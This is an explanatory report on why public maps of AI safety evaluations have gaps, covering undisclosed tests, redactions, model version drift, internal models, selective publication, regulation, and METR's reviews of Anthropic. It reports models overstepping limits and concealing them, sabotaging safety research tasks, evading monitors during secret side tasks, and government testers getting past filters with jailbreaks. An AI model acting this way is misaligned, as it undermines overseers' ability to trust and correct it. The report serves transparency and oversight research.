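A blank doesn't prove that the company skipped the test, and companies seldom say outright that they did. Z.ai did so in one case, when it told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 shows that its weapons tests did not include an uplift trial, an experiment that compares how far people get on a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Anthropic had run such trials for the previous version, Opus 4.6. The documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 doesn't mention one. The institute concludes that no company ran an uplift trial on its flagship model. That is probably right, but for most of the nine companies the only evidence is that they don't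 mention a trial.

Sometimes testing is limited by the tester's capacity. OpenAI says METR did not evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because METR lacked the capacity and gave priority to a longer joint project.

### Tests that companies ran but barely reported

Outsiders rarely learn about safety tests that companies don't publish, so the evidence for them is sparse and indirect. Z.ai told the institute that it released the same version of GLM-5 that it had used in its final round of safety evaluations. This implies that Z.ai ran such evaluations, but its documentation describes none for biological or chemical weapons.

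Meta tested Llama 3.1 for weapons risks but, as *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out, reported only that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". For Llama 4, according to the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta mentioned expert-designed tests but did not describe their method or scope. In 2026, it published a long report on a newer model, Muse Spark, with a detailed description of the weapons tests. A map compiled from detailed company reports would therefore show Meta starting weapons tests in 2026, although it had run them on at least two earlier models.

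A company can also publish one kind of safety test and leave out another. Bowen and colleagues distinguish tests of what a model could do without its safeguards from tests of whether the safeguards work. In July 2025 they found that most companies reported only one of the two. In their own small experiment, the first kind of test alone would have made OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o look equally risky, because each answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the questions became realistic requests for help with chemical weapons, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

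Companies that bring in outside testers still control much of what is published. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that non-disclosure agreements cover results from before a model's release, and that it has the final say over which findings appear in the system card. Google DeepMind also has the final say over the summaries in its own documents. Anthropic reviews what its outside testers want to publish and may remove parts. OpenAI said that some evaluators, including government institutes in the United States and Britain, themselves prefer to keep some of their full findings private. Testers who examine OpenAI's public models after release may publish without its approval.

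### Scores without reasons

Many published results lack the information readers need to interpret them. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually gave scores but did not explain why those scores meant the model was safe. For example, OpenAI tested its o3 model on four sets of biology questions. The model did well on the first set and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It did not explain how it reached that conclusion or what score would have changed it.

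Published scores can also be too low. A model's performance depends on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts and number of attempts that testers give it. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of automated AI research. The score rose to about 0.72 when it later allowed the model several attempts.

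Extra attempts can easily make that much difference. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds in 15% of attempts has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. The same principle applies to DeepMind's score, although that score is not a simple success rate, so this example does not reproduce DeepMind's calculation. A single attempt is the fairer measure if a user has only one chance, but several attempts are more realistic if the user can keep trying and pick the best result.

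Stein-Perlman admits that the examples of poor elicitation were cherry-picked because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. Some reports have improved since. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with groups of PhD-level biologists and set numerical thresholds for some tests in advance. But the experts who graded companies for the 2026 index still found few numerical thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a company will add safeguards.

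### Redacted passages and tests that outsiders cannot repeat

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examines whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected customers, might take harmful actions on its own. Anthropic says it removed text from the public version because the text might help someone misuse AI or might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Anthropic gave the same reasons in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025).

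At least four footnotes in the Mythos report mark text that Anthropic removed to protect intellectual property. One follows a statement that the model can solve much longer mathematical problems when it writes out its reasoning than when it doesn't. The public version omits the two lengths, which would help readers judge how much the model could work out without writing it down. Other reports have larger gaps. The contents page of Anthropic's general risk report of February 2026 lists an entire appendix as redacted, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions five passages that METR could read but the public cannot.

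When a company reports a result from a test that it keeps private, readers have less to go on than with a redaction, which at least shows that something was removed. Anthropic used two tests of whether Mythos Preview could carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On one of them, SHADE-Arena, the model succeeded in about 3.8% of cases with long written reasoning, up from about zero for earlier models. The other, Minimal-LinuxBench, is not public, so outsiders can't run it, although Anthropic believes that it better represents how its own staff use the model.

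Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the system card for Anthropic's next models with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or proprietary scoring methods. Others need a large computing budget, or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to customers. At the time, outsiders could not have repeated even the simple tests, because Anthropic had shut both models down for all users in response to a US export-control order.

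Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It credits Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' models and about test questions that had leaked into training data. The finding covers headline results in general, including tests of skill. A result that nobody can repeat may be correct, but outsiders cannot catch a mistake in it.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to check. They rate the reproducibility of a standard image-recognition benchmark as high, that of a typical safety score as low, and that of a system card's overall conclusion about risk as close to zero. For example, when a company reports that red teamers found no dangerous help with weapons, it almost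 never publishes the protocol or the threshold for "dangerous". The ratings are the paper's judgements, not counts from a sample of reports, but they fit the Mythos case, which the paper chose because Anthropic had been unusually cooperative. Third parties could not reproduce the main safety claims in that case, even with a technical report, a risk report and outside evaluations.

### Results for a different version

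Even a complete report may describe a different model from the one customers use, because companies often change a model after release, along with the filters and instructions around it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) checked whether outsiders could match nine providers' published safety results to the models those providers were serving.

| Property | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
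| Offer versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Document model names that stay fixed to one version | 5 |
| Name the exact version tested in the safety report | 1, in part |
| Let outsiders confirm that the model served is the one tested | 0 |
| Allow outside benchmarking in their terms of service | 3 |

Over 19 months, DeepSeek gave customers ten successive releases under the name "deepseek-chat." A researcher who tested "deepseek-chat" at the beginning and end of that period would have tested two different models.

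OpenAI's extensive system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which dated version produced the results. Anthropic comes closest to linking its results to a released model. It states that it ran its evaluations of Opus 4.7 on the released version, but for some dangerous capabilities it reports the highest score from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This makes sense for estimating the worst case, but readers don't get the released model's own score for those capabilities.

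Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and that the model card did not mention them. For details of many tests, the card refers readers to a report on the older Gemini 3 Pro.

Abraham and Bucknall measured what providers disclose, not how often they change models without notice, so the missing connection does not mean that the published results are out of date. One rater scored the providers, and a co-author then audited the evidence. Of the six providers counted as restricting benchmarking, only Cohere explicitly forbids it in its terms. The other five forbid using the service to develop competing products, which might or might not cover a safety test.

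A better system is technically possible. The hosting service Replicate labels each version of a model with a code computed from its contents. An evaluator who records the code can later confirm that the version being offered is identical to the one tested.

### Models that never leave the company

Outsiders can test a public model themselves even if the company publishes nothing about it, but they cannot test a model that only the company's staff use. Such a model may have no system card, and outsiders may not know that it exists.

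Internal models can also be among the most capable and have unusual access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes companies using models to do AI research, write training data and evaluate other models. A faulty or misaligned model doing this work could weaken safety research or pass its faults on to its successors. Companies have no standard way to report how long these models work without human direction, or what share of the models' changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The Future of Life Institute limited its indicator for dangerous capability tests to public models because companies disclose too little about internal ones.

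Tests before public release may come too late for this danger. OpenAI told the institute that the model was already in broad use inside the company before outside testers finished. The institute wrote in its summary that only OpenAI disclosed this timing, but its tables also include an answer from Meta, whose outside tests came before broad internal use.

Anthropic used early versions of Mythos Preview extensively inside the company before releasing the model. In rare cases these versions took reckless measures to complete a difficult task and then seemed to cover them up. Anthropic acknowledges that it was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" when it first used the model internally. It discovered the most concerning behaviour of that early period through this use, not through its evaluation suite, and then added training to discourage it. Anthropic published these details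 on 7 April 2026 because it was releasing the model to customers. Even this may have been late, since *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that launch partners had access well before that date.

Anthropic has since disclosed a model that it does not plan to release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes "Model 2" as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the company's strongest model for customers at the time. Model 2 had not gone through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's report also covers another internal model, broadly similar to Mythos 5. If a company never mentioned an internal model, the public would not learn that tests had been skipped.

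### Why companies withhold tests

Companies have several reasons to keep tests private, and each hides something different.

| Reason | What it tends to hide | Whether it depends on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous detail | Prompts, protocols and answers about weapons or attacks | Partly, since a correct answer is more dangerous to print than a wrong one |
| Protecting test items | Questions and answers that could end up in training data | No |
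| Competition | Training methods, use of computing power, abilities of unreleased models | Partly, since a strong result may reveal a lead or advertise one |
| Legal and reputational risk | Failures, incidents and weak oversight | Yes, since bad results do the damage |

The first two reasons usually justify withholding a test's contents but not its score. For example, OpenAI reports how GPT-5.5 did on 350 virology questions that the biosecurity group SecureBio keeps private. SafetyPrompts and other maps of open datasets have to leave such tests out, so they tend to show gaps for biological weapons even if companies test for them thoroughly.

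Competition affects internal models most. Charnock and colleagues point out that how a company divides computing power between internal and public models could reveal its research strategy. If rivals learned that a company had shifted a lot of computing power to internal research, they might feel pressure to speed up their own. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing summaries of most such information and giving the details to regulators or trusted reviewers.

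If a company's models work with little human oversight, publishing a summary may limit the damage to its reputation, but regulators could still find the practice concerning. Lawsuits are another risk. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against OpenAI and Google over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. A test result showing that a company knew about such a failure could help a plaintiff.

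Outsiders often can't tell why a company withheld a test. The institute warns that companies have an incentive to under-report alarming results and may cite hazardous information as a reason to limit transparency. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for published research. They propose that confidential reviewers examine any test that is too sensitive for the public. If even those reviewers cannot see it, a paper's authors should not use it to claim that a model is safe enough to release.

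### How selective publication distorts the picture

Publication is selective when the decision to publish depends on what a result shows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies run 1,000 safety tests, of which 300 give worrying results and 700 give reassuring ones. If they publish 90% of the reassuring results but only 40% of the worrying ones, 16% of the published results will be worrying, compared with 30% of all results.

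| | Worrying | Reassuring | Share worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Published | 120 | 630 | 16% |
| Unpublished | 180 | 70 | 72% |

If companies run 1,000 safety tests and 300 give worrying results, the true share of worrying results is 30%. If companies publish 40% of the worrying results and 90% of the reassuring ones, the public sees 120 worrying results and 630 reassuring ones, so 16% of the published results are worrying, about half the true share. If the rates are reversed, the public sees 270 worrying results and 280 reassuring ones, and the worrying share rises to 49%.

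In general, if w is the true share of worrying results, and b and a are the publication rates for worrying and reassuring results, the share that the public sees is

s = wb / (wb + (1 − w)a)

Dividing the worrying share by the reassuring share turns this into a simpler relation:

s / (1 − s) = (b / a) × w / (1 − w)

Only the ratio b/a affects whether the published share is skewed. If companies publish 10% of their results regardless of outcome, the public sees few results, but the published share matches the true share on average. If readers know only that the ratio is between 4/9 and 9/4, as in the two examples, a published share of 16% could mean a true share anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

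The same process can distort a map, even though a map counts tests and not their results. Suppose companies have run 20 tests in each of two categories, with 2 worrying results in the first and 16 in the second. At the original publication rates of 40% for worrying results and 90% for the rest, a map would include about 17 tests from the first category and 10 from the second. The category with more worrying results would look less thoroughly tested, although companies had run the same number of tests in both.

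### Which way the selection runs

Some evidence suggests that the public record is too reassuring. Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 compare a draft of its August 2026 report with internal records. According to The Next Web, the model's review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also objected that Anthropic had removed an entire incident that was among the most informative about how well its models behave. An AI model is an unusual judge of its own developer's safety report, but Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them.

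Worrying results can also be public but easy to miss. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this result in the system card, but Simula considers it the clearest case of a model looking better than the evidence warrants, because the card gives the result little emphasis beneath a reassuring headline. A map would record the test correctly even though a reader who skimmed the card might miss the result.

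Companies do publish some unfavorable results. Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that they published worrying scores and then failed to explain why the model was safe. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 is slightly more misaligned than its predecessors, and Meta reports that Muse Spark without safeguards reaches the company's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that for eleven months it had run contractors' conversations without the filters that block help with biological weapons. It also raised its estimate of the risk that its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The February report had not considered the contractors' platforms, so the lower estimate seems to reflect an oversight rather than a decision to hide something.

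These examples prove that companies publish some worrying results, so b is above zero. They don't show whether b is larger or smaller than a, because nobody outside the companies knows how many results of either kind remain unpublished. Finding out would require a full list of the tests a company ran, ideally drawn up before anyone knew the results.

The examples also come disproportionately from Anthropic, because it publishes the most about its own risks. Mistral has no redactions because it reported no dangerous capability tests. Counting visible redactions would therefore make Anthropic look more secretive than Mistral, even though Anthropic discloses more.

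The direction of the skew may well differ between kinds of tests. A high score on a cyberattack test is worrying, but it also shows that the model is capable, so a company has a commercial reason to publish it. Bias results give a company no such reason, and one developer's employee told Reuel and colleagues in an interview that their company downplays bias. A single correction factor for all unpublished tests would therefore probably be wrong, even if somebody could estimate it.

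### What an empty category can mean

When a map has no entries in a category, there are at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different check.

| Explanation | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| No test exists | In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues found no test of whether speech generators work equally well in different dialects | Ask specialists in that subject |
| The map missed the test | SafetyPrompts left out PHTest, which was public before its cutoff | Search again with other terms, and compare with other maps |
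| The test is filed elsewhere | Z.ai reports a score on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, as a measure of skill, while Anthropic uses CyberGym to assess cyber risk | Look through related categories and tests of general ability |
| Nobody published the test | Meta ran weapons tests on Llama 4 but disclosed neither method nor scope | Ask the company, or someone with access to its records |

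A blank in a map of safety evaluations may mean that no suitable test exists, that the search missed one, that an unclear taxonomy led to one being misclassified, or that a company ran one without publishing it. Researchers need to invent a test only in the first case. A better search would fix the second, a clearer taxonomy would fix the third, and the fourth depends on disclosure. A blank in a single company's system card may also mean that a suitable test exists but the company chose not to run it.

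The category for automated AI research is empty in Bench-2-CoP for several reasons. The Future of Life Institute lists tests of this ability by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind used RE-Bench, a public set of research tasks that is not among the six benchmarks in Bench-2-CoP. OpenAI used 20 problems that had each delayed its own research by at least a day. It published the results but not the problems, so even a perfect search for public questions would not have found them.

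## What laws, outside evaluators and shared records add

Some of what companies test in private reaches people outside the company. A law may require a company to report it, an outside evaluator may examine it and publish conclusions, or a shared database may collect results that are public but scattered.

### What companies must report by law

California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced AI models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only their own staff use. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act has substantially identical text, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The EU Code of Practice, which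 applies only to companies that sign it, calls for more detail than the state laws, but most of that detail goes to the European AI Office.

| Document | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California) | Everyone | The company's plan, with redactions |
| Report on a new model (California) | Everyone | Summaries of risk assessments and their results, with redactions |
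| Summary of risks from internal use (California) | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing required |
| Report of a critical safety incident (California) | The same office | Anonymous combined figures once a year, from 2027 |
| Model report (EU Code) | The European AI Office | A summary, if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |

The documents on internal use matter most, because outsiders can't test a model that never leaves the company. In California, a developer must send its summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Under the EU Code, the model report must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The AI Act doesn't specify whether it covers purely internal use, but the Code defines "use" to include use by the company that signed it.

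A company that reports on fixed dates three months apart can miss the period when it is using a new model internally but has not yet announced it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. A six-week period has slightly less than an even chance of including one of these reporting dates. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

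The state laws also let companies decide most of what goes into their safety plans. They require a developer to describe its safety practices and follow its own plan, but they set no minimum standard for the plan, so a company that promises little testing can comply by doing little. Delaney and colleagues propose a common template to fill this gap. It covers the means, motive and opportunity for harm by a model acting on its own and for harm by an employee who misuses one. For a model, "means" would include its scores on tests of hacking or AI research, "motive" any signs of misbehaviour, and "opportunity" the systems it can reach and how closely people watch it.

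A map could record the public frameworks and summaries, and to some extent the redactions. California lets a company remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but the company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the material. A map could therefore list a redacted assessment as an entry with unknown contents. It couldn't list the summaries of internal use, so a category for tests of internal models might look empty even if a state office received four reports on them every year.

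### Testing by governments

Governments also test models themselves. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute non-public versions of the filters that screen conversations for harm. The testers got past the filters with hidden instructions, ciphers and "universal jailbreaks", which work on many different requests. The companies used the findings to strengthen the filters, and outsiders know about this work because the companies chose to describe it.

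Much less is known about the current American arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the arrangement works like licensing in practice, although the order says it creates no licensing requirement. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement.

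Because the US government's testing framework isn't public, a map can note that it exists but not which dangers it covers or what counts as failing. If the framework were published, people compiling a map could add its tests to the right categories even if every result stayed secret.

### How much an outside evaluator gets to see

"Tested by a third party" can describe very different work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. The time ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

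The paper proposes three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read the output, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
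| AL3 | White-box: full access to internals, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

More access mainly helps evaluators miss fewer dangers. Someone who can test only the public product may find that its filters block every request about weapons, which shows little about what the model could do without them. More access can also prevent false alarms, since evaluators with more time can rerun a surprising test. Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match three standards for "appropriate" access in the EU Code, but the Code doesn't spell out what each standard requires, so the match is their interpretation.

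*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, instead proposes four levels for grading how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when changes to the model or its safeguards undermine them.

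Neither scale measures how much the public learns. Evaluators can have deep access and publish almost none of what they saw, or test a public chatbot and publish everything. A map of outside evaluations would need to record access and disclosure separately.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR judged the redactions justified on balance. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear.

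In May 2026, METR was much more critical, finding that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how staff used the company's models, which METR considered weak evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey, internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers of the public report could have noticed some weaknesses in the argument but could not have checked that evidence.

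METR's most ambitious review studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

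METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. Anthropic's score on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

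METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, AI added 80% of the old pace and everything else added 20%.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could support an account in which progress jumped once, at Mythos, and its rate otherwise stayed the same. Adding recent internal models makes that account much harder to defend. A map limited to released models would have missed this evidence, however thorough the search.

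### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR found other evidence more persuasive than the index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

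METR had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic used its power to redact and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the public case is incomplete, but they can't check the missing part. Mowshowitz infers that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw all of it might become less certain.

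METR separately reviewed Anthropic's public statements about acceleration in its August risk report, where Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

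In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is set at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. It is met if the company observes or expects such progress and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing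 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The August statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which readers most needed to know because the estimate was so close to a threshold. A map compiled in September would have recorded the company's public figure correctly but misled readers about what the company believed. METR's access led to a correction about three months after the report's date.

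This one case can't show how often public and private reports differ, and outside reviews aren't always heavily redacted. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, that review was much lighter and relied only on the internal version of the report.

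In early 2026, METR also assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says that METR wrote a private report for each company, and that the company could then approve the non-public evidence METR disclosed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about acceleration may have been harder to publish because it was commercially valuable to rivals.

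For each such review, a map could record the dates, what the evaluator could access, what the company could redact, and whether the conclusions depended on hidden evidence. Without these details, the map would count eleven weeks of work inside a company as one entry, the same as a short benchmark.

### Putting scattered results in one place

Some information is missing from maps because the company published a score without the details that would make it useful. STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a proposed standard for what developers should report about each dangerous capability evaluation, including what it measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. Its first version concentrates on chemical and biological tests. Someone compiling a map could use the same list to record which details a system card omits.

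*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), another project of the EvalEval Coalition, presents a database that stores results, which STREAM doesn't do. The database combines descriptions of benchmarks, records of test runs and information about models. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Much of the work is matching names, since a model may be listed as "gpt-4" in one source and "gpt-4-0613" in another.

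The database also separates results that share a benchmark's name. For example, a reader might see that OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a well-known mathematics test. The record shows that this is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a smaller version of the test, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The score is therefore not comparable with another model's score on the full test.

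Of the 213 GPT-5 results in the database, 202 (95%) lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The basic settings are the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and the maximum length of its output. A low length limit can cut off the model before it reaches an answer, so its score can change with the limit. Tests of agents need further details about how the agent worked and what limits it had.

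Only 27 of the 213 GPT-5 results (13%) are first-party, meaning that they come from OpenAI. At most 11 of the 213 include all the basic settings, so at least 16 of OpenAI's 27 are incomplete. An outsider trying to repeat a test with incomplete settings would have to guess at least one of them. A map that recorded only the total number of results would make GPT-5 look better documented than it is.

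The rest of the database is similar.

| Question | What the database checks | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone repeat the test? | Basic settings | 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one |
| Is the benchmark well documented? | 28 fields, such as its goals and known limitations | The median benchmark has 10.7% of the information |
| Has more than one party reported a result? | Sources for each pair of model and benchmark | 98.2% of 49,865 pairs have only one |
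| Do different organisations agree? | Scores that differ by more than 5% | 94 of 181 groups with several organisations (52%) |

Among 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders reported results for, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. The zero may partly reflect how the database collects results, since settings that a developer gives in an appendix to its system card may not reach the database. Some reasoning models also don't let users choose a temperature, so a missing temperature is not always an omission.

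Only 0.8% of safety results come from developers alone, compared with 15.1% for tests of agents. Reuel and colleagues take this as a sign that independent reporting is more common in safety. That is true of the public results in the database, many of which come from leaderboards, but it does not show that outsiders do most safety testing. The 213 results leave out unpublished tests, such as any that OpenAI ran on GPT-5 and kept private.

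### Cost, hazardous information and box-ticking

Companies can reasonably object that documenting more takes staff time and that giving outsiders access takes even more, because someone has to set up safeguards and supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues reply that standard terms would shorten negotiations and that a company could appoint one person to deal with evaluators. A separate proposal by Charnock and colleagues for internal models would require benchmark scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They think this is manageable because companies already report results from some of the same tests when releasing a model.

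Paperwork can also be automated. Evaluation Cards takes most of its information from existing sources, because developers and researchers have seldom filled in new forms. A separate framework with a similar name, *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), recommends templates that are easy to complete and don't require tests that need excessive computing power. Its sample card for the model Qwen3-4B-Base lists eleven results for abilities such as mathematics and coding, but the sections for safety tests and third-party risk assessments contain only "N.A". Even a short form like this lets readers see what is missing, though it doesn't explain why.

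Hazardous information is a more serious problem, and it includes descriptions of security as well as details of weapons tests. Delaney and colleagues would put information about defences against malicious employees in a confidential annex for regulators, because publishing it could show those employees how to avoid detection. Brundage and colleagues suggest redacted audit reports for the public and full ones for company boards and, in some cases, regulators. These arrangements protect the details but leave outsiders dependent on the few people who can read everything. For most tests, a company could still safely publish the subject, date, model and tester, which would be enough for a map to include the test.

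Evaluators can leak information. Access to a model's word probabilities can reveal details of its design, and an evaluator given an unfiltered version of the model could misuse it. To limit these risks, Charnock and colleagues propose temporary accounts, records of what evaluators do, and rooms where they can read documents but not take them away. The evaluator METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

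Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because a company can fill in every field about a badly designed test. Evaluation Cards measures how complete the documentation is, not how good the test is, and deliberately gives no grades. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a checkbox exercise too. They propose letting auditors choose their own methods and criteria, and creating a body to oversee the auditors. A form isn't enough for either remedy, because both depend on people with enough expertise and independence to reject a polished but weak report.

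However, a form can make selective publication easier to detect if companies fill in part of it before they know the results. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a plan registered in advance, but so far it is empty for all 635 benchmarks. If developers used it, readers could compare the planned tests with the published ones and ask about any that were missing.
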